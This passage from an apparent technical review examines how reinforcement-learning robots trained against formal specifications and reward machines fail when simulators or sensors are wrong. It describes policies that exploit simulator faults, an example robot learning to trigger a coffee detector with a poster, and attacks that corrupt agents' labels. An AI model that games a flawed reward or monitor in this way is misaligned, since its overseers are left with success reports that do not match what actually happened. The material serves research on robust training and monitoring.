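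For a neural network, $L$ is hard to calculate and can vary sharply from place to place. A drone heading straight for the obstacle may pass it on the left or the right depending on a difference of a few centimetres. The monitor also adds jumps. A small error can delay the move from "fly to q" to "fly to p" by a step, and SPECTRL then uses a different network for that step. Aljalbout and colleagues list other causes, such as small numerical integration errors that accumulate over long tasks, and chaotic effects that make a policy fail unpredictably from slightly different starting conditions.

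Measuring a simulator's accuracy over one step also doesn't show how accurate it will be over many. Singh studied learned simulators of the ANYmal D robot, which are neural networks that predict the robot's next state and then run forward on their own predictions. Networks trained to predict one step ahead were more accurate over a single step, but two seconds into a rollout their errors were 2.6 times as large as those of networks trained on their own eight-step predictions.

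Some learned simulators estimate their own error from how much several networks disagree. Singh found that this disagreement ranked predictions well by reliability but underestimated the size of the error. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, against 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. An engineer who set $h$ from these estimates would make it far too small.

### A drone that runs out of fuel

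SPECTRL's simulator is simple enough to show how one wrong number can turn a success into a failure. The robot starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel. Each unit of distance burns 0.1 × |x| units of fuel, where x is the horizontal coordinate, so travel along the y-axis uses no fuel. The drone's task in Jothimurugan and colleagues' introduction combines a return trip with a fuel limit, though none of the seven specifications they tested on this robot does. Let q be (5, 10) and p be the starting point.

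A cheap route goes left to the y-axis, up the axis and right to q, then back the same way. It stays four units clear of the obstacle. Ignoring noise, each crossing between x = 0 and x = 5 burns

$$\int_0^5 0.1\,x\,dx = 1.25 .$$

The round trip has four crossings, so the robot uses 5.0 units and has 2.0 left. If it goes to the exact centre of both targets, its score is the minimum of 1, 1, 4 and 2.0, which is 1, the highest score the task allows.

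If the true coefficient is 0.15, the trip needs 7.5 units of fuel, and the tank runs dry on the last crossing, about 0.7 units short of the centre of p. The simulated fuel level at the end of the trip is wrong by 2.5, which is more than the score of 1, so the margin argument does not cover this flight. The total variation bound does not cover it either, because the fuel formula has no noise.

The task was still possible. A target counts as reached anywhere within one unit of its centre, so the robot could have turned round just inside the near edge of q and stopped just inside the near edge of p, using about 5.5 units of fuel at the true coefficient. But training in the wrong simulator pushes the policy away from this solution. The score is the minimum of its four terms, and with 2.0 units of fuel to spare in the simulator, the smallest terms are the ones for reaching q and p. Moving closer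 to the centres raises the score, so the policy learns to do that, using fuel the real robot doesn't have.

The monitor's verdict depends on where its fuel reading comes from. With an accurate gauge, the fuel register drops to zero and the monitor records a failure. If the software instead calculates fuel from the commanded velocities and the simulator's formula, the register shows 2.0 units left. The drone has come down inside the target p, 0.7 units from its centre, so even a perfect position reading satisfies "reach p", and the monitor reports success although the tank is empty. A model monitor, which checks whether observed motion fits the model, would have detected nothing unusual until the tank was empty, because the drone moved exactly as predicted until then.

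### Why training favours the simulator's errors

The discussion so far has treated the simulator's errors as bad luck. Training makes them worse because it compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. A policy can score high either because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They treat the physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, as random draws from a distribution. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the average return of the policy with parameters $\theta$ when the physics is $\xi$, and let $J(\theta)$ be its average over all possible $\xi$. Training sees only $n$ draws and maximises

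$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i).$$

Ordinary training in one simulator has $n = 1$, and domain randomisation uses many draws. The bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta),$$

and it is never negative. To see why, choose any fixed policy $\theta$. The best simulated score is at least as high as this policy's simulated score, whatever the draws. Taking averages, the expected best simulated score is at least $\mathbb{E}[\hat J_n(\theta)]$, which equals $J(\theta)$ because the draws are unbiased. This holds for every policy, including the one that is truly best, so the expected best simulated score is at least $\max_\theta J(\theta)$.

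The proof shows that the bias appears even when the simulator is right on average about each policy. The drop in score from simulation to the robot is usually larger than $b$, because $b$ compares the simulated score with the best possible policy's score, and the policy that won in simulation may not be the best one.

Suppose 100 policies would each succeed 80% of the time in the real world, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best policy in simulation would appear to succeed about 93% of the time. Searching 1,000 such policies would raise that figure to about 96%, but the chosen policy would still succeed only 80% of the time in the real world.

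More simulated test runs would not correct the figure, because the error comes from the simulator's physics. A million more simulated rollouts of the winning policy would still give about 93%.

In practice, policies that fly almost the same route share most of their errors, so 100 of them offer fewer chances for a lucky error than the 100 independent errors used in the calculation. But besides choosing among policies, a learning algorithm adjusts them step by step to raise the simulated score, which can lead them further into a region where the simulator's physics is wrong.

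The theorem also covers only errors that the distribution of $\xi$ includes. If no draw includes a sagging battery, the average over draws doesn't account for one. The simulated score can then be too high for every policy, or too low if the omitted effect helps.

### A specification does not close the gap

A formal specification prevents loopholes where the reward differs from the task, but not loopholes in the simulated physics, because the monitor evaluates the rollout that the simulator produces.

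SPECTRL's simulator can miss collisions because it moves the robot in jumps of up to one unit in each coordinate, and the monitor checks for the obstacle only at the end of each jump. Obstacle O is the square from 4 to 6 in both coordinates. A robot that jumps from (3.8, 5.2) to (4.8, 6.2) is 0.2 units outside the square before and after, so "avoid O" holds at both steps with a score of 0.2. But the straight line between the two points runs through the square for about 0.85 units, so a real drone flying along it would hit the obstacle.

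Jothimurugan and colleagues report no policy that did this, and the scoring somewhat discourages it because a wider path gets a higher obstacle score. But when fuel or time was short, a policy would gain from cutting the corner, and every theorem about the monitor would still hold.

### Learned policies that exploit simulator faults

Researchers usually say that such a policy exploits the simulator, though it has no notion of the simulator or of cheating. Its parameters scored better than the alternatives during training. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator represents poorly.

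The best-known example is a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues published in 2020, in which two teams of virtual agents trained against each other in MuJoCo, a physics engine that roboticists also use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' forts, a move the designers had not intended to allow. After one fault was fixed, the agents found others. The example shows how readily training finds faults in a physics engine, but because the game involved no robot, it does not show how much harm those faults do on hardware.

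A robotic fish is an example closer to engineering practice. The simulator in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) uses a model of the water that takes little compute and was fitted to swimming motions of moderate size and speed. The model omits unsteady vortices and other effects. When the policy controlled the motor directly, it learned to command a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The paper's explanation is that the policy is not penalized for effects the model omits, so training tends to push it outside the range in which the model is valid. This explanation fits the mechanism well, but the researchers say their experiments do not prove it, and they never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish.

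Singh's audit, which has the most detailed figures, took policies trained inside 33 learned simulators and ran them in a separate physics model of ANYmal D. Only the simulator that the original researchers had released and lightly altered copies of it produced policies that walked. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, including one that predicted the test physics more accurately one step ahead. Exploitation may account for some of these failures. Singh's starting data, recorded from walking, contain no falls, and the network that predicts falls is trained only on true states, never on the simulator's predictions. A policy could therefore learn a motion that would topple the robot without the simulator predicting a fall.

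More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released simulator on new physics data. All 18 became more accurate than the original at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. A likely reason is that accuracy was measured on recorded states, while a policy in training reaches other states. Aljalbout and colleagues' definition of the dynamics gap has the same limitation, since it averages the simulator's error over states and actions from the real system. That average can be small even if the error is large where the policy has learned to exploit it.

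Singh's physics test was itself a hand-built simulation, and it covered one robot with one gait on flat ground. A fall in that simulation is weaker evidence than a fall by the physical robot.

### Failures on real robots

Muratore and colleagues did test policies on two laboratory machines: a Ball-Balancer, which tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and a physical cart-pole. They trained some policies in a single simulator, using the manufacturer's values for the physical parameters and adding noise to the observations. These policies solved both tasks in simulation.

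The researchers ran each policy 40 times on the real Ball-Balancer, starting the ball from eight positions. The policies trained in the single simulator failed in all but two trials. They also failed every trial on the Cart-Pole, where each policy had ten. Policies trained across randomly varied simulators transferred in most cases, so the machines worked and a learned policy could do the tasks.

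This is a very large drop, and it happened on simple machines with known equations of motion. Each Ball-Balancer trial lasted only four seconds, though that is 2,000 control steps. It is less clear that exploitation caused the failures. A policy can also fail because it is fragile, meaning that any change in friction or delay would upset it, whether or not it exploited an error in the simulator. When Muratore and colleagues varied parameters one at a time in simulation, the policies trained on a single model lost performance sooner than the others as the ball's mass, the friction and the delay moved from their nominal values. That pattern fits fragility at least as well as exploitation.

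Policies can also transfer well from a single matched simulation. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged robot with its own MuJoCo simulation. They matched the simulated motors' gains and force limits to the hardware, and policies learned in simulation worked on the robot. They say some physical effects, such as overheating, remain difficult to model.

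To look for exploitation, researchers can run several policies both in simulation and on the robot and calculate the correlation between the results. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes a score of this kind. A value near 1 means that policies which do better in simulation also do better in reality, while a value near 0 suggests that the policies have exploited the simulator, since their simulated advantages disappear on the robot. The test requires running the suspect policies on hardware, and Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy which has exploited modelling errors can damage the robot.

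## What goes wrong when a sensor is wrong

Now suppose instead that the simulator is exact but the drone's sensors make mistakes. A wrong reading may lead the policy to choose a bad action, but the next correct reading replaces the wrong one. The monitor also uses the wrong reading, and it may store the result until the flight ends. An error that lasts one step can therefore change what the drone does for the rest of the flight.

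### False and missed arrivals

Suppose the drone is at (5, 7.6) on its way to q at (5, 10), and for one step its satellite receiver reports (5, 9.7). The drone is 2.4 units from the centre of q, but the reading is only 0.3 units from it, so the condition for leaving monitor state 1 holds. If the policy takes the transition, the monitor moves to state 2 and register x₁ stores a score of 0.7. The receiver works again at the next step, but the drone turns for home, as its policy has learned to do in state 2. If no other register ends below 0.7, the flight receives a reward of 0.7, although its true score is −1.4.

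Nothing later in the flight can correct the mistake. A SPECTRL monitor can stay in a state, but its graph has no other cycles, so no path leads from state 2 back to state 1. The partial-credit formula relies on this property because it uses the length of the longest path to a state, which a cycle would make infinite. Jothimurugan and colleagues' theorem that only successful rollouts earn a positive reward still holds, but it now applies to the sequence of sensor readings, which doesn't match the actual flight.

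SPECTRL offers some protection because its policy can decline a transition whose condition holds. A policy that has learned to wait for a higher x₁ may ignore a false reading at the edge of the target, though it is more likely to accept one near the centre. A reward machine advances automatically the first time its labelling function returns "coffee". But it can contain cycles, so a designer can add a transition back to an earlier state for cases where later evidence shows that the robot has no coffee.

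A missed arrival usually does less damage, because the robot can try again. If the drone is inside the target and the detector fails to register it, the monitor stays in state 1 and the policy keeps steering towards q. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of missing the drone, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.1%. The delay uses up a few steps and a little fuel. But a permanently faulty detector would keep the drone at q until it ran out of fuel or time.

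Whether a robot recovers from a missed detection also depends on how it trained. Suppose the office robot picks up coffee but its detector misses the pickup. The robot is at the coffee machine while its reward machine is still in the first state. With perfect labels, that combination never follows a pickup in training, so the policy may never have learned what to do there, and the robot may stand still. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method covers this combination because it updates every machine state from each real step, so a robot trained that way can learn to step away and come back for a second cup.

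### False and missed collisions

Errors in the measured distance to the obstacle O are permanent, whether the reading is too low or too high. Register x₃ holds the smallest distance measured so far, so one false echo from the range finder can lower it to 0, where it stays. The flight can then no longer earn a positive reward, even if the drone never touches anything.

The false echo may also make a real collision more likely. The distance to O cannot fall below 0, so after a first contact in training, a route through the obstacle scores as well as a route around it. A policy that has learned this in the simulator could respond to a false echo by flying into the building, because it takes x₃ as an input. This possibility follows from the scoring formulas. Jothimurugan and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it happens, because their readings were exact.

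A missed collision has the opposite effect. If the drone scrapes the building at a step when the range finder returns no echo, x₃ keeps its earlier value, say 0.7, and the monitor records a success as long as the drone can still fly to p. The only evidence of the collision is outside the monitor, such as a damaged rotor or another sensor's readings.

Small random errors can also bias the result, because the monitor combines many readings. Suppose the drone flies alongside the obstacle for 40 steps at a constant distance of 0.7, and each reading has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the 40 readings will average about 0.27, so the drone appears to have passed much closer than it did, which makes an "ensuring" clause too strict. Random error also makes an "achieve" clause too lenient. If the drone hovers 1.2 units from the centre of q, just outside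 the target, the chance that at least one of ten readings with the same error falls inside is about 82%.

The margin argument used for simulator errors also covers sensor errors if no reading is off by more than $h$. But a false echo or a misidentified doorway can make a reading off by any amount.

### How much is a detection worth?

A common way to describe a yes-or-no detector uses two numbers. Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the condition is true, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the condition is false. To work out what a detection means, one also needs the prior, which is the probability that the condition is true before taking the reading into account. Bayes' rule then gives

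$$\Pr(\text{true}\mid\text{fires}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prior}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prior} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prior})}.$$

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an example in the grid-world office. The grid has 9 × 12 = 108 cells, two of which contain coffee, so the prior probability that a cell contains coffee is 2/108. The coffee detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. When it fires, the probability that coffee is present is only about 0.65.

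In 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, the robot spends 200 at a coffee cell, and the detector fires on 198 of them. It also fires falsely on 106 of the other 10,600 steps, or 1%, so only 198 of the 304 detections are correct. The absence of a detection is much more informative, because the probability that coffee is present is then only about 0.0002.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since even perfect sensitivity would raise the probability after a detection to only 0.654. Raising it to 0.95 by improving specificity alone would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. A second detection would raise the probability above 0.99, but only if the errors are independent. A detector that mistakes an object for coffee will probably make the same mistake the second time.

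The figure of 0.65 also depends on the prior. A robot that knows its way to the coffee machine doesn't spend equal time in every cell of the grid. If it spent one step in ten at a coffee cell, the same detection would mean a 92% chance of coffee. The paper estimates its priors from how often each proposition occurs in the environment. A robot that always knows its own position, like the one in this example, could do better by learning which cells contain coffee.

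False alarms also accumulate over a run. If the coffee detector is 99% accurate at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 steps without coffee is $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 0.33. A reward machine that acts on every detection would send the robot to the office without coffee on about a third of such runs. A false detection of a decoration would also end the task as a failure. If the decoration detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the coffee detector's, the chance that at least one of the two gives a false alarm in 40 steps is about 0.55.

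### When the reward depends on the sensor

The errors described so far affect a policy that learned from correct readings, so a better sensor would solve the problem. Errors in the readings that determine the reward during training are harder to repair because they change what the policy learns.

The coffee detector has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the reward machine gives a reward whenever it detects coffee and then the office, a robot that stands in the office for 40 steps without fetching coffee collects the reward on about a third of its runs. Early in training, before the robot has completed the real task, waiting in the office may be the best behaviour the learning algorithm finds.

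False alarms that the robot can trigger at will are worse. If a poster of a coffee cup always sets off the detector, the robot can earn the reward nearly every time by looking at the poster and then going to the office. If the poster is closer than the coffee machine, this policy earns more reward than getting real coffee. The learning algorithm has no way to distinguish correct readings from false ones, so it trains the robot to set off the detector. Installing a perfect detector after training would reveal the failure, but the robot would still go to the poster.

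*Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives a small, harmless example of a detector shaping a policy. The agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid to a green square. A separate task monitor observed the grid through trained classifiers and gave extra reward when the agent satisfied a specification. A classifier output of at least 0.5 counted as true, but the monitor subtracted a penalty if the output was 0.9 or lower.

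One specification asked the agent to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner exactly once, and never the other. Both corners earned the same final reward. The classifier for the top-right corner worked perfectly, but the one for the bottom-left corner never gave an output above 0.87, so visiting that corner always brought a penalty. The trained agent went to the top-right corner. This was a good result for Verma and colleagues, who wanted their agents to comply in a way the monitor could observe. It also means the quality of a classifier decided the route. They trained only one agent type on this specification and checked its compliance by watching it.

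A wrong monitor state can cause problems even when the rewards are correct. Li and colleagues simulated a driving task in which an agent had to collect a package and return home, with a penalty on arrival if it had run a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it could not see the colour of the light when it reversed into the intersection. Although it received the true rewards in training, including the penalty, an agent whose monitor accepted the detector's best guess often reversed through red lights to save time.

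Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the monitor could not represent uncertainty about whether the agent had run the light. With the same kind of monitor, their mining robot often delivered pyrite, even though it received no reward for doing so in training. If the rewards in the driving task had come from the same camera, the agent might have received no penalty for reversing through a red light.

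*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* assumes that the agent always knows when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, which gives the agent one reliable source of information. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable when a supervisor, such as a person, can judge the outcome accurately. That is practical for delivering coffee, because a person can see whether the coffee arrived. A supervisor who sees only the end of a run would find it harder to judge an "ensuring" clause, because a brief violation may leave no trace.

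### Experiments with wrong labels

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much wrong labels harm agents that learned from correct ones. They used QRM, an algorithm that learns a separate estimate of future reward for each state of the reward machine. Using correct, hand-made reward machines, they trained ten agents in each of two simulated grid worlds, then tested every agent on 1,000 runs of up to 500 steps.

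In Cookie World, pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent has to find and eat it. In Symbol World, one room displays a symbol and sometimes an arrow. The agent must go to the matching symbol, and if there is an arrow, it must go to the one in the room the arrow indicates. In both worlds the agent sees only the room it is in, so it relies on the reward machine to record what it saw earlier.

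The noise level is the probability that the program corrupts the label at each step. To corrupt a label, the program picks one of the events in it and replaces it with a randomly chosen event, or deletes it if the random choice is the same event. A typical error therefore combines a missed reading with a false one. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, his master's thesis, reports the same tests and adds a version in which errors only delete events. The success rates were:

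| Noise level | Cookie World, events replaced or deleted | Cookie World, events only deleted | Symbol World, events replaced or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 88.3% | 92.9% |

Most single errors did no lasting harm. A successful run in Cookie World takes about 36 steps, so at 1% noise about 30% of such runs would contain at least one wrong label. Yet the agents failed on fewer than 2% of runs. Many labels don't affect the monitor state when they occur.

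False events did much more damage than missing ones. At 50% noise, Cookie World agents failed on 55% of runs when the program could insert false events, against 12% when it could only delete true ones. This may be because an agent can recover from a missed event. If it presses the button and the reward machine doesn't register it, the agent can press it again. After a false event, the machine may be in a state that doesn't match the world, and the agent then follows the wrong part of its policy. Every failed run lasted the full 500 steps, so the agents ran out of time without doing anything the reward machine treats as an error.

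Failures in Symbol World were rarer but different in kind, with every failed agent going to a wrong symbol about as quickly as successful agents reached the right one. Nodari and Cerutti explain that the reward machine fixes the goal when the agent first sees the instruction. An error at that step can move the machine to the branch for another symbol, and correct readings afterwards don't bring it back. Errors at other steps rarely matter. In the thesis, agents that could miss events but never receive false ones completed every run, even at 50% noise.

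Noise caused more failures in Keys World, a third environment in the thesis. At 50% noise, the failure rate was 81% when the program could insert false events and 59% when it could only delete true ones. Both figures come from a single agent, because the others had learned policies that worked only with the random moves used in training. A second group of agents, trained with reward shaping, had similar failure rates of 79% and 64%.

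How much noise a policy can tolerate depends heavily on the task, and especially on how many steps can permanently change the monitor state. Li and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments as evidence that current reward-machine algorithms are brittle. That description fits Cookie World, but Symbol World agents still succeeded on 93% of runs with half their labels corrupted. The tests also cover only one algorithm in small grid worlds, with errors drawn independently at every step. They don't measure the effect of repeating the same error, as a dirty lens or a badly placed sensor would.

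### Deliberate interference

An attacker can choose when the errors happen. In Nodari's experiments, the attacker could alter some of the labels that reached a trained agent, but did not change the policy, the reward machine or the environment. He focused on attacks that hide true events from the agent. For a real robot, the closest equivalent would be someone who can block or tamper with a sensor.

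The most disruptive attacks made the standard agents fail on every run in Cookie World and Keys World, but they had to alter about 73% and 64% of the labels respectively. Nodari notes that a defender would have a good chance of noticing interference on that scale. In Symbol World, attacks on particular transitions of the reward machine caused failure on at most 12% of runs, because each agent could face any of nine goals and hiding one transition affected only one goal. A broader attack raised the failure rate to 70%, but it altered almost every label.

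Much less interference was enough in Keys World, where an attacker could make the agent fail on 66% of runs by altering about 0.2% of the labels. When the program deleted events at random from 1% of the labels, the same agent failed on fewer than 1% of runs. An average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm that well-timed errors can do. However, the result comes from the only usable standard agent, and Nodari acknowledges its low statistical significance.

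Reward shaping gave partial protection. Keys World agents trained with it failed on fewer than 5% of runs under comparably small attacks, and on 57% under the heaviest attack of the same type. In Cookie World, the attacker could still cause total failure, but had to alter 93% of the labels instead of 73%. Nodari suggests that shaping may leave an attacker less time to act, but did not test this. The size of the benefit in Keys World is uncertain because the comparison without shaping uses one agent.

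Nodari and Cerutti also helped write *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (October 2026), which addresses random label errors. It uses the same detector model as its 2024 forerunner, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, and replaces the single monitor state with a belief. The paper reports that agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-made reward machines under several noise settings.

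That defence is designed for sensors with known, fixed error rates, but an attacker can change those rates. Suppose someone blocks the coffee detector whenever the robot reaches the coffee machine. The detector's sensitivity there drops to 0, but the robot still uses 0.99 in its calculation. So when the robot is at the machine and the detector registers nothing, the robot calculates a probability of 0.0002 that coffee is present.

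## Tracking task progress when readings are uncertain

A monitor that stores a single state cannot represent uncertainty. If the coffee detector fires and only 65% of its detections are correct, the monitor still has to count the coffee as either fetched or not. The obvious fix is to store a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The policy can then take the uncertainty into account, for instance by going back for another cup. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate the belief, but a robot trained with the simplest one can learn strange behavior.

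### A hidden monitor state

With correct labels, a policy needs only the robot's state $s$ and the monitor state $u$. Without them, $u$ is hidden. Li and colleagues make this precise by building a POMDP whose states are pairs $(s,u)$ and whose transition probabilities are

$$P'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = P(s' \mid s,a)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\delta(u, L(s,a,s')) = u'\big].$$

Here $L$ is the true labelling function, $\delta$ is the monitor's transition rule, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The robot's state changes with the environment's usual probabilities, and the monitor state then updates deterministically from the true labels. The agent's observations depend only on $s$, so it has to infer $u$ from its history of observations and actions.

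The detector does not appear in this POMDP. Li and colleagues treat a detector as a program that processes the agent's observations, so its output contains nothing that the history doesn't already contain. A better detector therefore cannot improve the best possible policy, though it can make a good policy much easier to learn. (An additional physical sensor is different, because it adds new observations.)

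They also prove that hiding the true labels doesn't affect the best possible policy if the agent observes the full state, since it could in principle work out the labels from what it has seen. Under partial observability, hiding them can reduce the reward the agent is able to get. In their example, the world is permanently in one of two states that look identical, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step if its action matches the state. The agent can only guess which action is right unless it sees a label that is true in only one of the states, which would let it choose correctly every time.

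### Three trackers

Li and colleagues divide the problem between a tracker, which turns detector outputs into a belief about the monitor state, and a policy, which takes that belief and the history as inputs. They compare three trackers. In the formulas, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $M$ is the detector.

The Naive tracker keeps one guessed state $\hat u_t$ and treats the detector's best guess as the truth:

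$$\hat u_t = \delta(\hat u_{t-1}, M(h_t)).$$

An ordinary reward machine connected to an imperfect sensor works this way.

Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a probability $\tilde u_t[u]$ for every monitor state $u$. The detector now gives a probability to each possible label $\sigma$, meaning each set of predicates that could be true. IBU adds up all the combinations of previous state and label that lead to $u$:

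$$\tilde u_t[u] = \sum_{\sigma,\,u'} \mathbb{1}[\delta(u',\sigma)=u]\;\tilde u_{t-1}[u']\;M(h_t)[\sigma].$$

For example, if the belief that the robot has coffee is 0.2 and the detector gives a 0.5 probability of coffee at this step, the new belief is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) does without this step-by-step calculation. A model reads the whole history and outputs the belief directly:

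$$\tilde u_t = M(h_t).$$

The model is typically a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs. Researchers train it on histories for which they know the true monitor state.

### Digging twice in the same place

IBU's weakness is easiest to see in Gold Mining, Li and colleagues' problem in which the robot confuses gold with iron pyrite. The robot knows its position and has a fixed estimate of the chance that each cell contains gold, which is 0.3 for one cell.

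After the robot digs there once, IBU's belief that the robot has gold is 0.3. The belief rises to 0.51 after a second dig and is $1-0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, which is 0.83 for five digs. It should have stayed at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. IBU's calculation would be right if each dig had an independent 30% chance of yielding gold, but repeated queries about the same cell share the same error.

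IBU can also be wrong when a sensor's errors are independent. Take the coffee detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity, for which one detection means a 65% chance of coffee. Suppose the robot stays in the same cell and takes a second reading:

| Second reading | Correct belief if it repeats the first reading's error | Correct belief if errors are independent | IBU's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
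| Coffee detected | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Nothing detected | Not applicable | 0.02 | 0.65 |

If errors are independent, a negative reading cancels the positive one and returns the probability to its starting value of about 2%. IBU cannot make this correction because its belief can only move along the monitor's transitions, and the coffee task has no transition from "has coffee" back to "no coffee".

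Li and colleagues use a similar one-way monitor in a proof about consistency. They call a tracker consistent if some ideal detector would make its belief correct after every possible history. All three trackers are consistent when the agent observes the full state, because an ideal detector could then output the true labels. Under partial observability, only TDM is consistent. Naive cannot represent a probability such as 50%, and IBU cannot always use later evidence to revise its belief about an earlier event.

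However, consistency is a weak guarantee. Gold Mining is fully observable, so Naive and IBU are both consistent there, but neither works well with the robot's actual detector. TDM is consistent almost by definition, since its ideal detector is one that outputs the correct belief. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network comes close to that ideal.

### What the agents learned to do

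Li and colleagues tested the trackers in Gold Mining and three larger simulations. Traffic Light is the driving task in which the agent cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection. In Kitchen, an agent starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done, but the agent can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and drives to a portal. The colours in each episode are drawn from a set of 18, and the car has to learn which name goes with which colour.

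For these three environments, they trained neural-network detectors on 2,000 episodes each, generated by a random policy. These episodes contained about 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching, all labelled with the true predicates and monitor states. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the detectors on data from the policy as it learned. Gold Mining used the fixed estimates instead of trained detectors, and its version of TDM was IBU with a hand-written rule that only the first dig in a cell counts.

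An "Oracle" agent with access to the true labels gave an upper limit on performance. The other baseline had memory but no monitor. In the three larger environments, it was Recurrent PPO, which combines a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a recurrent network. Averaged over eight runs, TDM came close to the Oracle in all four environments, in both learning speed and final reward. The memory-only baseline made little progress in any of them. The results for Naive and IBU depended on the environment:

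| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs once in a pyrite cell rated 0.6, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
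| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

The light is usually red less than half the time, so when the Naive agent reverses through the intersection, its best guess is that no violation has occurred, and the monitor records none. IBU keeps the probability of a violation, which is enough for the policy to learn to wait. Crossing an intersection also gives IBU few chances to count the same evidence repeatedly.

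The IBU agent becomes more confident that the chores are done just by waiting in the foyer. At every step, it treats each chore as having a new 1/3 chance of being done, so after $t$ steps its belief for each chore is $1-(2/3)^t$. After ten steps that is 98% per chore, or about 95% for all three together. The actual chance that all three were done at the start is 1/27, or about 4%. The IBU agent therefore wanders around outside the kitchen until it believes the chores are finished. The Naive agent succeeds by luck, because 1/3 is below one half, so it assumes that no chore is done and goes in to do them.

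The IBU agent received the true rewards during training and its policy had its own recurrent memory, so in principle it could have learned to disregard the misleading belief, but it didn't.

In Colour Matching, a policy can compensate for a poor tracker. When Li and colleagues tested the trackers on 100 episodes of random driving, only TDM estimated the monitor state accurately, yet the agents with Naive and IBU still learned the task. The trackers were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and a trained policy can avoid this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar. A numerical score encourages a similar safety margin, but here the policy gains it by moving to where the detector is reliable.

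TDM's main disadvantage is that its network predicts the states of only one monitor, so each new specification requires a new network and new training data. Naive and IBU can reuse the same predicate detectors for any task built from those predicates. Li and colleagues also warn that some monitor transitions may be too rare in the data for a network to learn. This matters most for safety clauses, because a random policy may seldom produce the violations that are most important for the tracker to detect.

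General-purpose models could reduce the need for training data. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model, pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the agent. With these answers as labels, Naive and IBU estimated the monitor state almost as accurately as with detectors trained on the true labels. They measured only the belief's accuracy on recorded episodes and did not train a policy with GPT-4o's labels. Naming the colour of a square in a clean drawing is much easier than interpreting a real camera image. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but it could still give the same wrong answer each time the same scene appeared, and IBU would treat each answer as new evidence.

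### Learning the task from noisy histories

Li and colleagues assume that someone has already written the reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, which learns the machine from the robot's runs while training the policy. A machine that fit every run would also have to fit the detector's mistakes, so Prob-IRM does not require it to fit unlikely histories.

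The program first turns each uncertain history into ten definite ones by sampling each predicate at every step as true or false according to its estimated probability. Suppose a successful run contains a coffee detection with a probability of 0.65, followed by an office detection with a probability of 1. About 65% of the samples would be "coffee, office" and the rest just "office".

A logic-learning program called ILASP then searches for the reward machine with the lowest score:

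$$\text{score} = \text{length of the machine's rules} + \text{penalties of the examples it fails to explain}.$$

Before the program scales the penalties to a fixed total, each example's penalty is

$$\frac{k + 0.25\,k'}{n_c}.$$

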